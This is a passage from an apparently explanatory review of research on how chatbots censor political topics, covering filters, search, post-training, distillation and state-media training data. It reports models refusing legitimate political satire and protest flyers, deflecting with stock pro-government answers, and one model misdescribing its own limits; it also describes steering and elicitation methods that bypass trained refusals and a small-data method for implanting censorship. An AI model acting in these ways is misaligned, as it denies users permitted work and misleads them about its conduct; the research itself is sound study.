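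It is also unclear whether chatbots cite state media more than ordinary search engines do. FDD gives a few selected examples of a chatbot citing an outlet missing from Google's first 100 results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more systematic and informative comparison, made with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. It found state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates in AI answers and search results, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the web search itself.

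NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims and found that they did worse in Mandarin than in English. It attributes the difference to the sources available in each language, since state-sponsored content heavily influences Chinese-language websites. That fits prediction 5, that training and search will carry the state's preferred account. But the chatbots' training could produce the same difference, and only a comparison with search switched off would separate the effect of training from that of search.

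Chatbots' errors on false claims don't always come from their sources, either. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

### When the sources are hidden

There is far less evidence about search than about filters or training. The search-stage results for Chinese chatbots come mainly from one study that tested five services during one week of March 2025. Few of the questions in the large audit of Chinese chatbots' sources were political, and the political audits covered few Chinese chatbots. None of these studies measured whether a Chinese model repeats more official wording with search on, so that part of prediction 5 remains untested.

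The test is harder when a model doesn't list its sources. In July 2025, during a scandal over food that had given hundreds of children lead poisoning, Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek what had happened. DeepSeek replied that the government had taken steps to investigate, and its answers to further questions were equally vague. The event was too recent to be in the model's training data. DeepSeek may have skipped the search, found only official statements, or found detailed reports and left the details out. A list of sources would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

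Even when a chatbot lists its sources, the list may not show where the answer came from. Zhen and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Yuanbao listed an average of 10.5 sources per answer but referred to only about seven in the text. Doubao and Qwen didn't mark which source supported which sentence. Across all four services, 13% of the brand names in answers matched none of the listed sources, so they may have come from the model's training or from pages the user never saw. If a chatbot names an official who appears in none of its listed sources, a tester can't tell whether search supplied the name. The companies could explain where such names come from, but DeepSeek and Baidu didn't answer when Reporters Without Borders asked about their data sources.

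## Testing for control trained in after pretraining

A downloaded model runs without the company's filters and search system, so any censorship that remains almost certainly comes from its training. Post-training can teach censorship the same way it teaches a polite tone. The developer collects questions about a topic such as Taiwan and pairs each one with the answer it wants. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make those answers more likely, so anyone who copies the parameters also copies the censorship. The chosen answer can be an apologetic refusal, a deflection to economic growth or a statement of the government's position.

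Running the downloaded model is the first test, but it doesn't show why an answer is missing. A model that gives no account of the events of 1989 may have learned to avoid the subject in post-training, or it may never have learned much about it in pretraining. To tell which happened, a tester needs evidence that the model contains the missing facts, or a comparison with another model that had the same pretraining.

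### DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and users can read both. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected questions on 96 subjects that Chinese censors had targeted. About 90% came from Reddit and Twitter, and GPT-4o wrote the rest.

The researchers discarded any question that one of three American models treated as harmful, because R1's failure to answer it would have proved little. When they tried an existing set of 1,156 prompts about Chinese politics, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini-high also withheld an answer to about 83% of them. From the remaining questions, they kept the 10,030 that R1 failed to answer properly.

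R1 openly refused only 2.7% of these. A study that counted only refusals would have missed the other 97.3%, in which R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China and that reunification would surely come.

The researchers chose the 10,030 questions because R1 withholds answers to them, so those questions can't show how often it withholds answers. They therefore wrote 30 new questions on each of the 96 subjects. R1 withheld all 30 answers on 66 subjects and more than 90% of them on 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that led to a famine.

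This is partial evidence against prediction 4, that companies will need filters because trained control is unreliable. In the study by Ablove and colleagues, questions that drew a trained refusal did so in only about 60% of runs. Some of the difference is probably because this test counted stock answers as well as refusals, and a model that alternates between the two looks inconsistent if only refusals are counted. The test's topics also came from an archive of past censorship, so it doesn't show how R1 would handle breaking news.

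Whether R1 censors an answer seems to depend on the type of request as well as the subject. Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no censorship. An input filter for forbidden words should block a translation request as readily as a question. If a service translates a passage about Tiananmen but won't answer a question that uses the same words, the refusal more likely comes from the model's training than from a word filter.

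The researchers also put the 10,030 questions to DeepSeek's general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, which withheld answers to about 13%. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same pretrained network, so missing pretraining data can't explain why R1 withheld so much more. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models because the researchers had selected questions that R1 failed, but post-training must account for much of it.

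Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the questions when the researchers downloaded it and ran it themselves. The model was much stricter on its official website, which points to controls in the service. However, the 13 refusals don't include stock answers, so the downloaded model may be more restricted than it appears.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Testers can examine a reasoning model's reasoning as well as its answer. If the reasoning discusses a subject that the answer leaves out, the model was clearly able to produce text about it. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for such cases by asking R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 subjects from China Digital Times' archive of censored articles.

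Twelve prompts produced neither reasoning nor an answer. In another 72 cases (11%), the reasoning contained key terms from the prompt but the answer contained none. This happened most often when the subject was the legal system, politics or history. The researchers report that these cases mostly involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action.

The model's ignorance is unlikely to explain the 72 cases, but post-training may not explain them either. The researchers used DeepSeek's own service, and four of the 12 empty results came with the error message "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter. They would need to repeat the test on the downloaded model to find out whether the service caused the missing content.

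The comparison group is also small. None of its 20 harmless subjects, such as global warming and the Suez Canal blockage, lost all its key terms. But if the true rate for harmless subjects were also 11%, there would be about a 9% chance of this result.

Qiu and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the answers R1 should have given by giving its reasoning to V3 as a new prompt. Compared with V3's replies, R1's real answers were less likely to contain words such as "government" and "transparency", and more likely to contain "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*. The researchers interpret this as suppression combined with propaganda.

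This result is weak evidence. R1 writes both its reasoning and its answer, so a different model's reply is a poor guide to what R1 would otherwise have written. V3 may also have treated the reasoning as a draft to review, which would explain why the words missing from R1's answers included "comment", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve".

The two studies of R1 seem to disagree about how much it censors. Their different definitions of censorship explain this better than their choice of models. Naseh and colleagues count a stock answer that repeats the official position on Taiwan as censorship, but that answer would pass the keyword test because it contains the word "Taiwan". Qiu and colleagues suggest that the earlier study found more censorship because it used smaller models derived from R1, but that study found most of the censorship in the full R1 and almost none in the derived models.

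A match between the reasoning and the answer doesn't prove that a model is free of control. During training, DeepSeek assessed R1's whole response for safety, including the reasoning, so training may have removed forbidden material from both the reasoning and the answer. The comparison is also impossible when R1 skips its reasoning, as it did with most of the 10,030 questions.

### Facts that a model contains but withholds

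Within days of R1's release, *Auditing AI Bias* (Rager and Bau, 2025) showed that the model could describe the Tiananmen protests, a subject it normally avoided. When asked about them, R1 replied that it wasn't sure how to approach such a question and offered to talk about mathematics instead. After a small intervention in its reasoning, it described the protesters' demands, the declaration of martial law and the killings that followed, so it had clearly learned about the event.

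Tiananmen is unusually famous, so the same may not hold for less well-known subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tests this more broadly with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The researchers selected the 100 questions, out of 960, that one of the models answered least accurately and used 90 of them in the main test. They scored the answers against more than 1,500 facts, which they took from an American model's answers and checked with another model.

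The Qwen models often gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones. For example, one answer would praise the government's support for Uyghur culture and another would describe restrictions on it. The researchers then trained the models on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to China, which made their answers about the censored subjects more truthful. The examples contained none of the relevant facts, so the models must already have learned them.

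The study also tested lie detection by asking the censored models to judge whether their own answers were false, and they did almost as well as an uncensored model. This is weaker evidence that the censored models contain the facts, because a model could recognise an answer as propaganda from its wording without any information about the event.

No method removed all the false answers, and those that remained could be due to missing knowledge or suppression. The researchers also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so their results can't show how many of the facts missing from the models' answers are still in the models. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers.

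Changing the language of a question can also reveal facts that a model withholds. Frank found that GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but, when asked in Chinese, refused some about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The English answers show that it had the information. But Microsoft's Phi-4 also refused some questions in Chinese and none in English, so a difference between languages alone doesn't show that Chinese rules are responsible.

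### Asking a model what it won't discuss

Researchers choose the subjects for all of these tests, and they may leave out some that a developer has restricted. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tried to get a list of subjects from the model itself. Their program prompts a model to name sensitive subjects, then uses each new subject to prompt it for more.

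A model might name Tibet as a forbidden subject just because its training data described Chinese censorship, so the program checks each subject separately. It has the model write six requests about the subject and then submits them to the model. If the model refuses at least half the time, the program counts the subject as forbidden.

The researchers first tried this on Tulu 3, an American model whose developers have published its safety training data. The program found 30 of the 36 kinds of request that the model had learned to refuse, according to the study's breakdown (its summary says 31). Asking the model for a list found 28, so the program added little there. It was more useful on a DeepSeek model, where direct questions had failed to reveal the restrictions on Chinese politics.

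That DeepSeek model also provides some of the clearest evidence of what post-training can do. DeepSeek made it by training Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on answers from R1. In this test the original Llama answered requests about Taiwan, human rights and Chinese censorship, but DeepSeek's version refused them. Both models had the same pretraining, so DeepSeek's later training must have caused the refusals.

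The method can't show whether DeepSeek intended each refusal, because a model trained to avoid one subject may also start avoiding related ones it wasn't trained to avoid. It also detects only refusals, so it would find nothing in a model that answered every question with the official account.

### Signals inside the network

With a downloaded model, researchers can also examine the calculations that produce an answer. As a model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, which we can call *h*. A common method is to average these lists over a set of sensitive prompts and over a set of similar harmless ones, and then subtract:

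*d* = average *h* for sensitive prompts − average *h* for harmless prompts

Researchers call the result, *d*, a direction. It captures how the network responds differently to sensitive prompts than to the others. Researchers can measure how strongly a new prompt activates *d*, or weaken *d* while the model writes and see whether the answer changes.

Finding a difference between a model's internal numbers for sensitive and harmless prompts proves very little. Frank trained a simple classifier on these numbers, using 24 prompts of each kind, and it separated the two kinds perfectly in all nine models. It also perfectly separated prompts about food from prompts about technology, and even prompts with random labels. With 48 prompts and 4,096 numbers for each, a classifier can nearly always find some pattern that fits the labels.

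A better test is to train the classifier on some subjects and try it on another. Across eight models, it sorted 92% to 100% of the prompts correctly this way. But it scored 98% on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the same as on two of Alibaba's models. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, also distinguished sensitive prompts internally but refused none of them in English, so a model can represent a subject as politically sensitive without censoring it.

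To test whether the direction affects the answers, Frank removed it from four models and concluded that three of them then answered accurately. The published counts support this only weakly. Across those three models, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive answers fell from six to four. One of the three was Microsoft's model, which had little political censorship to remove.

In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the change also reduced the accuracy of its answers. Only about 1% were accurate, and 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. If a model gives a false answer after an intervention like this, the intervention may have caused the error.

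Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, used a more specific signal. They noticed that models derived from R1 often skipped their reasoning on sensitive questions, which they call thought suppression. They scored each prompt as follows:

suppression score = probability of skipping the reasoning − probability of starting it

A score of 1 means that the model is certain to skip its reasoning, and −1 means that it is certain to reason. The researchers found an internal direction that closely tracked this score in a model with 7 billion parameters. They also compared 1,455 politically sensitive prompts with 513 harmful ones, such as requests for help with crimes:

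| Model size | Sensitive prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Reasoning skipped on sensitive prompts | Reasoning skipped on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 25% | 7% | 60% | 2% |
| 7 billion | 32% | 23% | 75% | 5% |
| 32 billion | 44% | 26% | 75% | 3% |

Skipped reasoning is a useful sign of trained-in control, but testers also need to check the answer. In a sample of 300 responses from the Llama-based model, Rager and colleagues found that 96% of refusals came without reasoning. But 40% of the responses without reasoning weren't refusals, and some were short answers to harmless questions. The sign may also be specific to DeepSeek, because switching reasoning on or off made little difference to the honesty of the Qwen3 models.

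When Cyberey and Evans weakened the suppression signal, the model listed reasons why Tiananmen is a forbidden subject in China. On Taiwan, the model described the issue as complex after a moderate change and called Taiwan an independent nation after a larger one. The Tiananmen answer suggests that the model had withheld information. The Taiwan answers are harder to interpret, because a strong enough intervention may simply push a model from one political position to another.

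### Trained answers that favour the state

Models other than R1 also give stock answers. In the sample of Chinese-language answers that Frank had people check, one of Alibaba's models promoted the Party's position 94% of the time and a small DeepSeek model 78%. Zhipu's GLM-4 never did, and 88% of its answers were accurate. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini promoted the Party's position in 9% of its answers but evaded the question in 59%. The two coders agreed fairly well on which answers were propaganda (0.79 out of 1).

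The contrast with GLM-4 supports prediction 1, that companies will differ widely. It also makes it less likely that Chinese-language pretraining alone produces the official account, since Zhipu presumably also trained on a lot of Chinese text. But the companies don't publish their full training data, so differences in pretraining could still explain part of the gap.

An AI judge rated the models almost neutral when Frank asked about comparable events in other countries. The slant was therefore specific to China rather than a general tendency to defend governments. Among the models Cyberey and Evans tested, between 33% and 44% of responses to sensitive prompts skipped the reasoning without refusing, and many of these also seemed to follow the government's position.

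### Whether the control survives in derived models

DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models, four based on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Llama, by training them on about 800,000 examples. Researchers disagree about whether this training also passed on R1's censorship.

| Study | Model derived from R1 | Finding | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | All six | Withheld 0.15% to 0.30% of the answers that R1 had withheld | Mainly university researchers, with funding from a US defence agency |
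| Cyberey and Evans | Three based on Qwen | Refused 25% to 44% of sensitive prompts | University researchers |
| Rager and colleagues | The larger one based on Llama | Refused requests on many Chinese political subjects | Mainly university researchers, with a grant from the funder Open Philanthropy |
| *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* | The larger one based on Llama | Stated far fewer falsehoods than R1 | One researcher at Anthropic |

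These backgrounds don't explain the disagreement, because the study with defence funding found the least censorship. The choice of prompts explains some of it. Cyberey and Evans probably drew most of their prompts from the same collection that o3-mini-high had largely refused to answer, so some of the refusals may reflect ordinary safety training. Such training can't explain the skipped reasoning, which was rare even on openly harmful prompts.

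The format of the prompt may matter more. DeepSeek recommends a setting that makes its models reason before they answer, and Cyberey and Evans left it off. Naseh and colleagues followed DeepSeek's advice on how random the answers should be. If they also used the reasoning setting, it could have prevented the stock answers. The smaller models would then contain the control but show it only in some formats, so testers should try prompts with and without the setting.

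Another problem with the Qwen-based models is that any official account in their answers could come from Alibaba, which trained the originals, rather than from DeepSeek. The Llama-based models are therefore a better test of what passes from R1.

The R1 study found that censorship mostly did not carry over to DeepSeek's own six distilled models, although *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites the study as evidence that it did. The study did show that a developer can easily transfer censorship on purpose. Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus some of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With ten stock answers, the model withheld 82% of its answers to new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it withheld 95.5%. When the researchers used ten identical refusals instead, the rate was 98.5%.

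The added examples hardly affected the model's mathematics and science scores, so ordinary performance tests wouldn't reveal them. But the censorship spread to Chinese political subjects that the examples didn't mention. Some over-blocking may therefore be a side effect of training, not the deliberate response to liability that prediction 3 assumes.

Distillation without political examples seems to transfer little censorship. CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* describes training OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS on a DeepSeek model's output. CTGT compared answers about Chinese events with answers about similar events elsewhere, for example the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The DeepSeek model's scores for the two groups differed by about 45 points on a 100-point scale. Every model trained on its output stayed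 within one point of the original GPT-OSS.

The training data contained nothing sensitive about China, so this result is compatible with the Taiwan experiment. A company that trains a model on a Chinese model's mathematics answers probably won't import the Chinese model's politics, but it might if it includes a few answers about Taiwan. CTGT works on AI for regulated industries, so it has a commercial interest in whether those industries can safely use models derived from Chinese ones.

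Retraining can also remove less of the control than it seems to. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about censored subjects and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to R1-1776 through Perplexity's service and found no refusals or stock answers. The answers still contained errors, including a false claim that the dissident Qin Yongmin had been a student leader in 1989.

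Rager and colleagues tested a version of R1-1776 with 70 billion parameters. A compressed copy, which stores each parameter with fewer digits to save memory, refused ten groups of Chinese political subjects, none of which the model refused at full precision. Perplexity's service behaved much like the compressed copy, and one of the company's engineers confirmed that it was running the compressed version. Perplexity had tested the full model during development but offered its customers the compressed one. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

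## Testing for the effect of censored and state-made training data

Developers choose how to post-train a model on political questions, but deletion and flooding can also shape a model through its pretraining text without the developer intending it. They could therefore affect American models as well as Chinese ones.

### How missing and repeated text shape a model

A statement that appears thousands of times in the training text influences a model more than one that appears twice. Suppose people publish 1,000 web pages that criticise a policy and 1,000 that support it. If censors delete 900 of the critical pages, supportive pages outnumber critical ones by ten to one. If the state then publishes 2,000 supportive pages of its own, the ratio rises to thirty to one. A developer with no political aim who collects every remaining page still trains the model on that mixture.

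Developers could partly correct for repetition. In the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Carlos Carrasco-Farré suggests not counting thousands of copies of one official story as thousands of separate opinions. Missing text is harder to correct for because developers can't count deleted pages.

### Two encyclopedias and two scripts

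Researchers first studied this problem with online encyclopedias, which developers often used as training text. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), by Yang and Roberts, examines how censorship affected Chinese-language Wikipedia and Baidu Baike, a competitor run by the search company Baidu, which reviews every edit before publishing it. China blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia in 2015, reducing its traffic by about 3 million page views a day and strengthening Baidu Baike. Developers of software that processes Chinese increasingly trained on Baidu Baike, perhaps because it was larger. It also gave better results on some tasks, so they had good technical reasons to choose the censored encyclopedia without being ordered to. Yang and Roberts studied word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, but they expected the problem to be much more general.

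*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) looks for "censorship bias" in large language models, meaning the effect of training on text that has survived censorship. This bias may make a model less likely to reflect prohibited views and more likely to reflect permitted ones.

Ahmed and Knockel proposed a test for this in 2024. They gave a model the same prompt in simplified Chinese characters, used in mainland China, and in traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The two scripts represent the same language, so a difference between the answers can't come from bad translation, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship. But much more of the simplified text comes from the censored mainland internet.

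The 2025 study tested seven American models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Lantern, prompts in simplified characters led to answers that were more neutral, less opinionated and more like censored text. Every model showed a statistically significant difference on at least one of four measures. This is weak evidence for a single model, since four independent tests at the usual 5% level would give at least one false positive about 19% of the time, but chance is much less likely to explain the differences in all seven.

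One measure was a program trained to distinguish Baidu Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles. Lantern reports that in a test on news, it classified 93% of Chinese state media articles as censored and 87% of articles from the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition as uncensored. The program may still respond partly to style, because the two encyclopedias differ in more than censorship. People in Taiwan and mainland China also hold different opinions, so some difference between the scripts might exist even without censorship.

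### State-written text in the training data

Ahmed and colleagues also searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, and found content from 325 of 326 Chinese government and state media sites, according to Lantern. The result shows that the text was available to developers, but not how much of it there was.

Waight and colleagues measured how much state-made text is in training data in the first of the six studies in *State media control influences large language models*. They used about 530,000 scripted newspaper articles from their earlier research and about 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl, for pages that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. Two people checked a sample of the weakest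 accepted matches and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

The search matched 3.1 million of 189 million pages, or 1.64%. Among pages that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. For pages about football and the weather, the share was close to the overall average.

This is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but the comparison is uneven because it counts state text copied anywhere on the web and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state text was about 12 times as common.

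Only 12% of the matched pages came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. A developer who excluded every known government and news site would therefore still collect most of this text. Removing duplicate pages wouldn't solve the problem either, because most of the matched pages shared only some passages with the state articles. These pages were still in CulturaX after its makers had removed duplicates.

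CulturaX is public, but outsiders don't know exactly what OpenAI and Anthropic train on. The second study therefore tested whether their models had memorised state text. The researchers selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state articles and about 1,000 that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it wrote something very close to the other ten. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. For example, a model perfectly completed a list of Party slogans ending with the "Two Upholds".

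Official language is formulaic, so a model might guess how a slogan ends without having memorised it. To check, the researchers looked up the opening words in a large sample of CulturaX. For 44% of the ordinary phrases, the opening words always led to the same ending, compared with about 6% of the state phrases. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, which makes memorisation the better explanation. Memorised phrases are one of the few traces that training data leaves in a closed model. They show that the model learned the words, but they don't show that the words changed its answers about China.

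### Adding state-written news to a model

Researchers have to vary the training data to find out whether state text changes a model's answers. In the third study, they continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers on similar topics and from the same years, and a third on general Chinese web pages, after removing any that matched the state articles. They then trained every version to follow instructions, mostly in English, and asked each one 144 questions about China. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than the original model's.

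After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. A result of 50% would have meant no change. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. After 64,000 examples, the versions answered one of the questions like this:

| Added text | Answer in Chinese to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
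| General web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The scripted and unscripted articles covered broadly similar subjects, so the difference between those two versions is good evidence that the state's wording matters. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese. A newer model, Llama 3.1, gave similar results.

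Commercial training may produce different results, because the researchers added the articles at the end of pretraining, when new text probably has more influence than text mixed in earlier. The experiment measured the effect of flooding but not of deletion, since the general web pages had already survived Chinese censorship. To measure the effect of deletion, researchers would have to train one model on an uncensored collection and another on the same collection without the pages that censors would remove.

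### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state text, they should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. The fourth study asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, about leaders, institutions and political systems. The researchers translated each pair of answers into a single language so that the nine people comparing them couldn't tell which was originally in Chinese. On average, these raters chose the Chinese answer as more favourable to China 75% of the time. For questions about other countries, they chose the Chinese answer 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

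The researchers then used AI judges to compare more models. The judges rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China 69% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude 3 Opus. The larger model from each company showed the larger gap. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when answering in Chinese. People who judged a sample of the answers reached much the same results.

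The fifth study found the same pattern with questions from real users. It used 822 prompts about Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. About 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with a request about Chinese politics. In roughly half of those, the user asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, so any slant could also reach people who never use a chatbot.

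These results support the part of prediction 5 that says training will carry the state's preferred account. They aren't quite the test the prediction proposed, because the judges assessed how favourable the answers were rather than how often they repeated official wording.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

China might be a special case, so the sixth study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Text in such a language, like Vietnamese or Turkish, is more likely to reflect the media of one country. The researchers asked GPT and Claude models about each country's politics in its main language and in English, then compared the results with the country's press freedom score.

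For countries with little press freedom, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to those in power than the English ones. For the freest countries, there was little difference or the local-language answers were slightly less favourable. The pattern mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. It generally disappeared when they used the local languages to ask about the United States or China, so these languages don't simply make a model's answers more favourable to every government.

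This is still a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ in many other ways, and people there may avoid criticising the government for reasons unrelated to the state's control of newspapers. The researchers acknowledge that each of the six studies' results could have other explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

### Older models, newer models and intent

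The main tests ran between November 2023 and February 2025 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models. The companies had essentially retired these models by the time the research appeared in May 2026, according to the researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The researchers therefore repeated the memorisation, language and country tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and recent versions of Claude, DeepSeek and Grok.

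The main findings held in newer models. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, reports that every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom still went with more favourable answers in the local language. The correlation was strong (−0.89), but it doesn't measure how much the answers differed. The newer models also memorised far more of the state phrases. Larger models generally memorise more text of every kind, so this doesn't mean that companies have started using more state media.

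The researchers found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence the models. The Chinese state wrote the scripted articles between 2012 and 2022, nearly all of them before ChatGPT existed, and presumably meant them for newspaper readers. The researchers expect governments to try to influence models now that they have a reason to.

### Refusing to criticise restrictive governments

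The study that ABC News reported, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), describes a different pattern, in refusals rather than opinions. In March 2026 the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It asked them about leaders and institutions in five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). It sent every prompt in English from Australia and switched off the cloud providers' extra filters, so the refusals almost certainly came from the models.

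When asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the others. They generally refused flyers more often than poems, which fits the idea that models are more likely to refuse requests involving collective action. Grok 4 Fast refused no requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of those about the restrictive places and 16% of the rest. Claude wrote all five flyers criticising Donald Trump and all five criticising King Charles, but none criticising Xi.

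The Board could not establish why, but it lists biases in the training data, the combined effects of different kinds of post-training, and deliberate restrictions as possible causes. The models' own explanations are too unreliable to help. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, sometimes claimed that it couldn't make protest flyers about any political leader.

Two results suggest that pro-government training text isn't the main cause. When the models gave an opinion, they were less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments, the opposite of what state propaganda should produce. They were also less likely to recommend protesting against those governments, often because of the danger to the user. This looks more like caution, which could come from safety training or from news reports about people jailed for criticising a king. Local laws can't fully explain the refusals either, since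 Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, where such criticism is legal, compared with an average of 7.5% for the other four free places.

### Why a gap between languages doesn't settle the cause

A model that praises China more in Chinese than in English may have learned to do so from state media, or from Chinese writers who sincerely hold those views. Post-training could also cause the difference. If a developer uses mainly English examples to teach a model to give balanced political answers, the training may only partly affect its answers in Chinese.

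The Llama experiment suggests that post-training matters. When Waight and colleagues translated their instruction examples into Chinese, the scripted news had a weaker effect, even though the content of the examples hadn't changed. The size of a language gap therefore depends on the language of post-training as well as the pretraining text, so it can't be used to estimate how much state media a model has learned from.

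A likely explanation is that pretraining creates the slant and post-training in English fails to remove it from other languages. Post-training in English is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models would then also describe the governments of Sweden and Norway unusually favorably in Swedish and Norwegian, and they don't.

The gap can also run the other way. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, by a Taiwanese legislator, scored models on whether they acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided Beijing's wording. DeepSeek's chat model scored five out of ten in Chinese but one out of ten in English, which the paper interprets as deliberate propaganda for foreign readers. With ten questions, a gap of four could easily be due to chance. If each question that was scored differently in the two languages was equally likely to favour either one, a gap this large would appear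 at least one time in eight. The Chinese questions were also in traditional characters, so DeepSeek may have drawn more on Taiwanese text when it answered them.

In Chinese models, deliberate training seems to matter more than language. Pan and Xu found a smaller difference between languages than between Chinese and foreign models. In Messing's comparison of nine newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

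Several comparisons can narrow down the cause of a language gap:

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same question in simplified and traditional Chinese | Bad translation, and some of the effect of post-training in English | Different opinions in mainland China and Taiwan |
| Questions about China and about other countries, each in both languages | A kinder tone towards all governments in one language | Post-training specifically about China |
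| Languages of countries with more and less press freedom | English post-training as the only cause | Other differences between the countries |
| Added scripted news and added unscripted news | The effect of Chinese news in general | Nothing obvious within the experiment, but commercial training may differ |
| The same pretrained model with post-training in English or Chinese | Pretraining as the only cause | As above |

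A more direct test would use an open-weight model whose developer has also published the version from before post-training. If the earlier version already shows the gap, pretraining must have caused it, and if only the later version shows it, post-training did. The earlier version continues text instead of answering questions, so testers would have to give it unfinished sentences about China in both languages and compare the endings. Outsiders can't run this test on the GPT and Claude models that Waight and colleagues tested, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the models' parameters.

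## How to locate the control in an unfamiliar chatbot

Each of these tests covers one part of a chatbot, but a tester with an unfamiliar chatbot doesn't know which part to test. It makes sense to start with the service as users see it, then remove one layer at a time and count the answers still missing after each step.

1. Fix the questions and the scoring rules before collecting any answers. Take the sensitive questions from existing records of censorship, pair each with one about a similar event in another country, and drop any that chatbots from several countries decline.
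2. Ask every question several times, in a new chat each time, on different days. If the service complains of too many messages, ask again later instead of counting a refusal, as Ablove and colleagues did.
3. Record both the screen and the data that the browser receives.
4. Switch search on for a random half of the runs.
5. Check whether the service runs the model it names.
6. If the company has published that model, download it and ask it the same questions with the same settings.
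7. If the company has also published the pretrained version, give it unfinished sentences about the same facts.
8. Repeat all of this in other languages.

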